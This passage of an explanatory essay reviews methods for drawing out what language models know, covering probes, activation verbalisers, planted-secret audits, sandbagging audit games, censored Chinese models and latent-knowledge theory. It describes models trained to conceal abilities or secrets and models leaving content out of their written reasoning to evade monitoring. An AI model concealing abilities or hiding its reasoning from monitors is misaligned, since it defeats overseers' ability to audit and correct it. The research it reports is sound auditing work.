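Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison they built a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept it fixed. "Club" might always be number 12 and "gig" always number 31. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe should get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its number. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

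selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe predicted 97.2% of part-of-speech labels and 71.2% of random labels correctly, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on parts of speech alone would make the flexible probe look marginally better, even though it predicted meaningless labels nearly as well. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its middle layer from 1,000 units to ten, its score on random labels fell to 80.6% and its score on parts of speech hardly changed.

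Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task rewards pure memorising, because it gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, even though "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method got 74.48% of the random labels right, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests pointed the other way, so it questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which automatically counts memorising against a probe.

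The idea has lasted because researchers can design a control for any shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's thinking would correct its answer if copied into a run without thinking. Activations from early in the thinking worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

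For factual questions, an obvious precaution is to train the probe on other subjects, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

### Searching for truth without labels

Labels also record what the researcher believes, which is awkward if she hopes to find out something that the model knows and she doesn't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and ran each through a model twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". Whatever the truth is, exactly one of the two versions is right. They looked for a direction that respected this, by training a probe to minimise the following quantity, averaged over all the questions:

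loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to 1, so if the probe gives them 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The right-hand term penalises indecision by squaring the smaller probability, which gives 0.2² = 0.04. Without it, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and still be consistent. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe wouldn't just detect which word came last.

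It worked surprisingly well. Across ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when its prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, but the probe on its activations still scored 83.8%. This looked like a way of separating what a model knows from what it says. (The method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.)

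*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the loss does not specifically favor probes that detect truth. A probe can minimize it by detecting any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning Manchester. The probe outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero, as it would be for a perfect detector of truth.

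The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, the probe was meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by their last word. In another, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion of the review, positive or negative, from someone called Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. The activations still carried information about the review, but less prominently.

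Alice is the more worrying case because a model has to track what characters believe to continue a story well, and a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the method by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately. This should remove distractions like the bananas, but the most prominent feature left over is not guaranteed to be knowledge.

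### Truth, or just recall?

Another popular way to find a direction is to average a model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions found this way that are supposed to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs that framed identical tasks.

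Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, but different tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For different pairs of wordings, the cosine was 0.37. Across four sizes of one model, changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation between a model's size and its score from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign of that correlation, and Noël could reproduce either result by choosing the wording. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

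Noël's study didn't measure truth directions, but researchers often build them with the same method, so one built from a single set of prompts deserves the same suspicion. Averaging over many wordings helps a good deal, while adding test items hardly helps. Noël doesn't conclude that models fail to represent being tested.

A probe can also separate right answers from wrong ones by detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of factual error. If a model has stored nothing about an obscure person and says she was born in Portland, it is guessing. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a strong and real association between the two, but the wrong one for this question. The Stone Roses answer is probably an error of the second kind, because the band did play the Boardwalk.

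Cheang and colleagues sorted 8,787 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the question. They counted an error as associative if this changed the output at least about as much as it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. There were 1,406 associative errors. The team then trained probes to tell correct answers from each kind of error. Given one correct answer and one unassociated error, the probes ranked the correct answer higher 91% to 93% of the time. For associative errors, the figure was only 58% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

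So a probe that seems to detect truth may mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Such a probe would be least useful on well-known subjects, where associative errors are most common. These errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Training the model to decline questions had the same weakness, since it learned to refuse 82% of those that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associative ones.

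Some of the similarity arises because the sorting selected errors that depended heavily on the subject, as correct answers do. Probes can also sometimes detect associative errors. Gemma's answer that BMW makes the Volvo B58 looks like an associative error, and Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the right answer above it. But a tester can't take a high probe score on a confident answer as evidence that the answer is right.

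### Changing the activations

A probe may also detect information that the model contains but doesn't use, such as how many words a question has. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the output changes. If she removes the pattern for Oasis from the activations and the model's probability of outputting "Oasis" stays at 0.15, the pattern was probably contributing nothing.

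When a model correctly completes a sentence about Obama, its early layers gather information about him at the tokens of his name, its middle layers carry this to the end of the prompt, and its late layers pick out the answer. Cheang and colleagues corrupted the activations at the name, blocked the transfer, and corrupted the activations at the end, each time measuring how far the output probabilities moved. All three steps mattered for both correct answers and associative errors, but much less for unassociated errors. The blocking result followed from how the researchers had sorted the errors, but the other two results did not. These interventions are better evidence than a probe score that associative errors come from the same process as recall.

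Interventions can mislead as well. If a researcher adds a pattern for Oasis and the model then outputs "Oasis", she may have supplied the answer herself, as the hint "Oa" might. To check, she should add the same pattern while the model answers a question about another band's first gig. If it outputs "Oasis" there too, she has learned nothing about what it had stored. A failed intervention isn't conclusive either, because the model may store the same information elsewhere.

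### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An activation verbaliser can describe activations in ordinary language, so a tester could in principle ask it which band the model represented internally.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each of these the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the copy's own activation h:

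new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so the formula keeps the direction of v but scales it to the length of h. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answered questions about an instruction the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

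Natural language autoencoders need no such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the reconstructor, which sees only the explanation, tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average error:

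loss = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

An explanation gets a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. At first the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries of text written by Claude. By the end of training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The loss does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable.

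The best evidence for verbalisers comes from tests on secrets that researchers planted in models. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word did not appear in the models' training text or in the prompts, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models of this kind. It named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On another kind of secret, instructions that reached the model in code, the figures were 59% and 52%.

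Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before any appeared in the reply, as if the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. These explanations led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

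They also tested whether an explanation described something the model used. Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verse was odd, but it would hardly have worked at all if the explanation had been made up.

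### Whose knowledge comes out?

A verbaliser is itself a language model with a great deal of stored knowledge. If it reads activations from the Boardwalk question and reports "Oasis", the tested model may have retrieved Oasis, or the verbaliser may have worked out from the activations that the question was about the Boardwalk and then recalled the band from its own knowledge.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalisers convey privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They took questions that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalisers, such as what a country's currency is, and gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B the original text without the activations. It got 64% right, the same as a trained verbaliser with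 the activations. With another model, Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy got 68% right and the trained verbaliser 61%.

These questions couldn't reveal whether the verbalisers ignored the activations. So Li and colleagues invented some people and trained a model on their biographies, which the verbaliser never saw. The verbaliser often got the details right when they fitted the stereotypes that went with the names. When the researchers shuffled the details, it mostly failed, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned. With invented countries, foods and sports, it scored zero.

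They also ran the reverse test, training the verbaliser on invented people about whom the tested model knew nothing. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the correct invented details between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so chance explains some of that, but probably not the higher figures.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the details may have been hard to recover from the activations. In a related test with fewer possible answers, a linear probe scored only 18% to 38%. Li and colleagues also tested verbalisers older than Activation Oracles. On a similar set of shuffled biographies, Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles got about 14% of the details right for open models, compared with 5% for a copy not trained on the biographies. The models that had learned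 the biographies could answer over 80% of such questions. So the oracles do extract some privileged information, but in that test they missed most of what the models could report when asked directly.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles did worse when they were trained on the model that a tester suspects. They trained models to keep one of five words secret while giving helpful hints about it. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret word, and to 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret word.

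Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a leaf model mostly missed "leaf" but could still find "moon", and the reverse held for an oracle trained on a moon model. A probe could detect the missed word inside the oracle, so the information had reached it, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers partly restored its ability to output the word. Perhaps the oracle learns to ignore a word that is present in every training example but is never the answer to a question. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and five words. Still, an auditor who trained an oracle on a suspect model could wrongly conclude that the secret she was looking for was absent.

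The 94% also needs some care, because when a model had just given a hint, a person might have guessed the word from it without any activations. But the oracle trained on the original model still did well when the helpful models wrote uninformative text, which is much harder to explain as guesswork.

### How far can an auditor trust an explanation?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their explanations often contain false details but usually get the theme right. For a text about a royal dynasty, the explanation may name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. On the Boardwalk question, an explanation that mentions Manchester bands would be decent evidence that the activations carry information about Manchester bands, but much weaker evidence that they represent Oasis in particular.

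*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however good, can guarantee that the explanations are true. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "Oasis" for the Stone Roses and "the Stone Roses" for Oasis, and the reconstructor always swapped them back. The reconstruction would be as accurate as before, but every human reader would mistake each band for the other.

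In practice, such private codes weren't the main problem. Denamganaï paired accurate descriptions of conversations with versions that changed one or two claims, and had a language model judge choose between them using only the explanations. Scores were scaled so that 0% matches the judge's accuracy with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect accuracy. The judge scored 12% for one tested model and about 25% for another, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from.

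A tester can read the conversation, but it doesn't show her why the model gave its answer. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and established the truth by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and neither they nor an Activation Oracle's answers revealed much about its effect. A tester who wants to know whether a nurse's pleading caused a false reassurance needs the same kind of information. This evidence suggests she should train a probe, which would require many cases where she already knew the cause.

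Anthropic is nevertheless putting more effort into reading activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that reading a model's answers and thinking may catch fewer problems as models do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. An explanation that may contain mistakes can still be useful if someone checks it. With the Russian replies, the explanations gave the researchers a suspicion, which they confirmed in the training data.

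## How should a method for drawing out knowledge be tested?

The researchers could check the explanation of the Russian replies against the training data. A tester who gets "Oasis" out of a model usually has nothing to check it against, because she is using the method to learn something she doesn't know. She therefore has to test the method beforehand on models whose contents she knows.

### What a method has to get right

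An obvious way to test a tool that supposedly extracts what a model has stored is to invent a fact, for example that a band called the Paper Herons came from Leeds, teach it to some models, and count how often the tool returns it. Without this test, if the tool later finds nothing, its user might conclude that a model lacked a fact when the tool was just too weak to find it. The tester also has to confirm separately that the models learned the invented fact. Otherwise, they would blame the tool for missing something that was never there.

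If a test used only models that had learned the answer "Leeds", a tool that gave that answer to every question about a band would pass perfectly. The tool should therefore also be tested on models that never learned the fact, where it should find nothing. These models should otherwise be as similar as possible to the first group, ideally trained on the same articles with that one detail left out. Without them, a researcher could mistake a lucky guess, or something the tool's maker built in, for the model's own knowledge.

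This comparison still misses some ways of supplying the answer. If the tool starts the reply with "L", models that have retained only that the band came from Yorkshire will say "Leeds" more often than untaught models. Sok and colleagues' crossed-cue control and Li and colleagues' privileged-information test each guard against a version of this error. The tester also supplies part of the answer if she tries fifty settings and keeps the one that returns "Leeds", so she should choose the settings using some facts and run the test on others.

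A method can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. If the tool repeatedly tells the model that its last answer was wrong, a model that correctly answered "Oasis" may switch to "the Stone Roses". Cooney and colleagues warn about the same mistake in retraining a model to verify its beliefs. A tester can check for this by running the tool on facts that the model already states correctly without being pressed. If those answers change, the tester can't assume the tool's other results show what the model believed beforehand.

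The result should hold across wordings too, or she may have discovered a quirk of one prompt. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for this weakness inside 16 models. They asked about 4,411 facts and maths problems, first in the original form and then with a different wording, format, context or language, and recorded the activations just before each answer. Their score for an item is, roughly:

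stability = 1 ÷ (1 + d)

Here d is how far the item's activations moved when the question changed, divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. The researchers first subtracted shifts that affected all the questions alike, such as the general effect of changing language. An item that moves that typical distance scores 0.5. Among the questions that Qwen2.5 7B got right in their original form, it got 83.8% right in new forms when the item was relatively stable and 66.3% when it was not. A model that answers correctly once may therefore fail when the question is reworded. Bigger models were not consistently more stable.

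Shi and colleagues also copied late activations from the original question into a changed version of it. This recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% for activations from a different item of the same kind. The copied activations clearly affect the answer, but because they come from just before the model answers, copying them may simply supply the answer.

She also needs to count how many questions a method uses, because otherwise she can't tell whether it works better or just makes more attempts. Asking a model a thousand questions with a tool will look better than asking one plain question, although a thousand plain questions might do just as well. She also needs to count the tester's hours, any access to the model's activations, and the right answers that the tool turns into wrong ones, as Sok and colleagues' cues sometimes did.

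### Does training reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, is an awkward way of drawing out knowledge because it can also add knowledge. If the facts being tested are arbitrary, training only on other facts avoids this problem. A model trained on the home towns of a thousand real bands would still have no way to work out where the Paper Herons came from.

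Skills are harder to test for because a model can learn a skill from examples and apply it to new cases. Keeping the test questions out of the training is therefore not enough, and the tester also has to ask whether the training could have taught the skill. One worked example may show a student who knows algebra what sort of answer the examiner wants, but it won't teach algebra to a student who has never seen any. The most direct check is to give the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill, whereas if only the model being tested improves, it probably had the skill already.

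In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during tests. One team trained some models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify those models. The rules required that the password give no help with the task, so a better score with it showed that the model already had the ability.

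Training on a single correct demonstration, far too little to teach a difficult subject, restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes raised the other models' scores too, perhaps because they had also been answering unhelpfully. The investigating team was therefore much better at restoring hidden abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. Even with training allowed, it classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms because of its own goals.

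A tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not care much about the difference. If an ability appears after one demonstration, anyone who has a demonstration and can train the model can produce it. But the difference matters a great deal if the tester wants to accuse the model of having concealed the ability.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose she has run the tool on 100 models that learned where the Paper Herons came from and 100 matched models that didn't. It returns "Leeds" from 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. (Leeds is a big city, and a model with no idea might well guess it.) Dividing one rate by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a positive result favours the view that the model has the fact:

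likelihood ratio = (60 ÷ 100) ÷ (20 ÷ 100) = 3

To use it, she multiplies her odds from before the test by 3. If she thought a new model was as likely to have the fact as not, her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If she started at 10%, her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is only 25%.

The second result can be checked by counting. If 10% of 1,000 models have the fact, the tool returns "Leeds" from 60 of those 100 and from 180 of the other 900. Only 60 of the 240 positive results come from models that have the fact. The starting probability therefore matters as much as the tool. It should be high for a fact with its own Wikipedia article and low for a fact from a parish council's minutes.

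She would gain more by making the tool guess "Leeds" less often for untaught models than by making it more sensitive. If it returned "Leeds" from all 100 taught models, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 5. If it still found 60 but guessed "Leeds" for only 2 of the untaught models, the ratio would be 30, and the 10% would become 77%. She should also measure the guessing rate for the kind of answer she is looking for, since an obscure village would be as hard to guess as the name Jethro. With only 100 models in each group, the current tool's true ratio could plausibly be between about 2 and 4.6.

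### Models with planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The information was a secret word to hint at, an instruction in code or the user's gender, as in some of the models that Karvonen and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues used. To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the information, such as choosing between two answers where the right one depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as ordinary models that were given the secret in their prompt.

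A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It read a conversation with the secret-keeping model and the output of an elicitation method, then guessed the secret. The researchers also had it guess from the conversation alone, since the hints there might give the word away. For methods that read activations, they also tried activations from the original model, before it had any secret. These didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, so the useful information came from the secret. The coded instructions were an exception, because the original model could already partly decode them.

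When the auditor worked from conversations that asked for the secret outright, the most successful methods had the model continue a text that someone else had begun. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and on the user's gender, though random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time. The same methods largely failed on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that word so strongly. Methods that read the model's activations generally helped, but less, and randomly disturbing its activations or choice of words did little.

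Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker results from activations to the way models refuse. A model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, so the secret is often absent from its activations while it refuses. If an auditor finds nothing in those activations, that is some evidence about what the model was retrieving at that moment, but very little about what its parameters hold.

How researchers plant a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, they trained two of the three kinds of model without any unrelated conversations. The activations were then always biased towards the secret, which made the methods that read them look unrealistically effective. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much ordinary conversation. Even so, each secret came from one short round of training, and a secret that developed over a model's whole training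 might be harder to find. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, and a patient questioner might have uncovered some of the secrets just by talking to the model.

These models all withhold information, so the results don't show that any of the methods would help a model that can't recall a fact, as the Boardwalk model can't recall Oasis. To test a method for that purpose, a researcher should create a recall failure, for example by training a model only on sentences that name an invented band before its club and then asking it which band goes with the club.

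### Secrets that nobody planted for a test

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects, such as the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models sometimes answer truthfully anyway, which suggests they have stored at least some of the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used these models as a less artificial test of elicitation methods. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model, and had a different model check those facts. Each censored model answered every question ten times. A fact counted as drawn out if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

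The smaller of the two main models, from the Qwen3 family, gave 26% of the facts when the researchers simply asked. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The examples never mentioned the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the model the facts. The facts also don't seem to have come indirectly from a Western model that had written the examples, because examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better.

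Guessing is a more serious worry. One question is about the symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and the list of correct facts includes candles and the image of Tank Man, who stood in front of a column of tanks. A model that had only become more willing to speculate would get candles right, because they are a safe guess for almost any commemoration, but it would not guess Tank Man. The study has no matched models that never read about these subjects, so it has no figure comparable to the 20 in 100 for Leeds. Guessing is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 26% to 73%, but it could explain some of it. Asking the same models about invented protests would give an idea of how much.

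The fine-tuning may also have worked by weakening the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since training on ordinary chat conversations also made the models more truthful, though less so. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants the facts, but they can't assume that the model is now honest, and no method removed all the false answers. Two methods that needed no training also worked well on three much larger Chinese models.

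Casademunt and colleagues then had the censored models judge the answers they had given. When told that an answer came from another model, the censored models spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. When asked to confess to falsehoods in its own answers, the smaller model did so more often after true answers than after false ones, so a confession from it suggested that the answer was true.

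### When nobody can check the answer

In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the harder problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including about things its developers can't observe. They called this eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the difficulty by contrasting two systems that training might produce. A "direct translator" reports what it internally represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

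*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and illustrates it with an AI weather reporter. The system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same reports, so they can check what it says about rainfall. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the temperature, so the system may be able to infer it, perhaps better than the developers can.

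On their definition, an answer y is honest if the system considers no other answer more probable, given what it has observed:

P(y | observations) ≥ P(any other answer | observations)

An honest answer is based on the system's own probabilities, so it can be false. A football referee whose linesman is right 99% of the time is still being honest when he passes on one of the linesman's wrong calls.

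During training, an evaluator gives the system one point for each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess and nothing for any other answer. As long as the evaluator is always right, a capable honest system and one that merely predicts the evaluator say the same things and score the same points. Friedl and colleagues also imagine that the wind gauge jams and reads "no wind" from then on. Suppose the system knows this and the evaluator doesn't:

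| Situation | Evaluator's best guess | Honest system | System that predicts the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: the gauge works and shows a strong wind | Windy | "Windy" | "Windy" |
| Afterwards: the gauge has jammed, and the other measurements suggest a storm | Calm | "Windy" | "Calm" |

Their impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluator both get full marks in training, so a method that could produce any system with full marks may produce the one that predicts the evaluator. The problem is worse if the evaluator also makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern. The honest system then loses a point at each mistake, and only systems that predict the evaluator get full marks.

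The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely or that any existing model is dishonest. According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy based on feedback and "only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce honesty. That seems to me slightly broader than what the theorem proves, because a method could look only at behaviour and still favour some systems over others that behave equally well. Real training probably does this, since neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, as Harris and colleagues point out. This would make honesty more likely if reporting one's own beliefs is simpler than modelling an evaluator, and less likely if it is more complicated, but nobody knows which is the case.

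Developers could also reward a system based on both its activations and its answers. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but they would first need a way of reading activations that passes the same tests as any other method for drawing out knowledge. The theorem also doesn't cover attempts to draw facts out of an existing model, for example with cues or probes. And it assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of a system that represents the weather in terms no human uses.

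Friedl and colleagues also assume that every system makes the best possible use of what it has learned, so a system in their theory never fails to recall anything. This assumption matters more for the Boardwalk model, because a real model could be perfectly honest and still answer "the Stone Roses". Even a complete solution to the latent-knowledge problem as they define it would not fix recall failures.

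As a small practical remedy, Harris and colleagues told the model during training how reliable its evaluator was. They had Qwen2.5 7B judge whether a user's sums were right and rewarded it for agreeing with the user, even about wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. Afterwards they told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a description it had never seen in training. It then accepted 22% of the wrong sums, compared with 48% for a model trained without such descriptions. But that result is an average over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, and while six worked well, three failed. The rewards alone evidently didn't determine what the model learned, which is the sort of ambiguity the theorem describes.

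### What a failed attempt shows

When the tool doesn't return "Leeds", that is also evidence, though weak, that the model lacks the fact. A failure is strong evidence only if the method rarely misses facts that a model has, and this tool missed the fact in 40 of the 100 models that had it. It also didn't return the fact for 80 of the 100 models that lacked it, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5, which halves the odds that the model has the fact. A starting probability of 50% falls to 33%, and one of 10% falls to about 5%. If the tool had found the fact in 99 of the 100 models that had it, a failure would have reduced the 50% to about 1%.

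Trying a second method helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent failures of this kind would lower the 50% to 20%. But methods often share a weakness. If training has suppressed a particular word, several ways of getting the model to continue a text may all fail on that word, and the third failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The tester also learned the tool's success rate from models prepared for the purpose. A model that stores the fact differently or hides it better may defeat the tool more often, in which case a failure is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the models that were hardest to catch had learned to imitate the answers of a model that really was weaker, so their transcripts looked just like those of a model with nothing to hide. Instead of writing "the model doesn't know this,"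 she should report that a method that finds such facts 60% of the time in models of a certain kind didn't find this one in a given number of attempts.

Testers have often also looked at a model's thinking and taken it as a good sign if a fact or a plan didn't appear there, but this sign is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) gives the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their thinking when told to,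 although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps as their basic training improves, and that some later training can give them more control over what they write. A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without written steps can also retrieve a band's name that way. The tester can therefore conclude very little if "Oasis" is missing from the model's written thinking, though finding it there is still good evidence.

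## Is an agent to blame for failing to bring to mind what it knows?

A model that misses a dangerous drug interaction it has stored has made a mistake, but whether it is to blame is a separate question. People blame each other for forgetting things, and philosophers disagree about when this is fair. A standard case comes from George Sher. Alessandra drives to her children's school on a very hot day with the family's border collie, Sheba, in the back of the van. Picking up the children has never taken long, so she leaves the dog there. Inside, she finds a dispute over a badly judged punishment that takes several hours to sort out, and she forgets about Sheba. When she gets back, the dog is unconscious from the heat.

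Alessandra knew where Sheba was the whole time, in the same sense that the man at the party knew Jethro's name. A reminder from anyone would have sent her running to the van. She meant the dog no harm and had no reason to expect a long delay, yet most people feel that she is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the main attempts to explain this feeling and some arguments that it is mistaken.

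### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that blame for acting in ignorance always goes back to something the person did while knowing it was wrong. Suppose John works at a gym and presses a button he takes for a light switch. It starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John didn't know what the button did, so he is to blame for her injury only if he is to blame for not knowing. People can't simply choose what to believe, so if his ignorance is his fault, it must be because of something he did earlier, such as throwing away the instruction booklet unread.

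The same question then comes up about the booklet. If John didn't realise he ought to read it, he is to blame for throwing it away only if *that* ignorance was his fault, so we have to look for a still earlier act. We can stop only when we reach something John did while fully aware that, all things considered, he shouldn't. If there was no such act, he isn't to blame for Mary's arm. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame "tracing".

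On this view, forgetting counts as ignorance. Zimmerman argues that a person can act on a belief, or against it, only if she is conscious of it at the time, so Alessandra's stored beliefs about the dog did not make her omission a knowing one. She would be to blame if she had thought, while parking, that she always loses track of time at the school and ought to take Sheba in with her, and then hadn't bothered, but in Sher's story she had no such thought.

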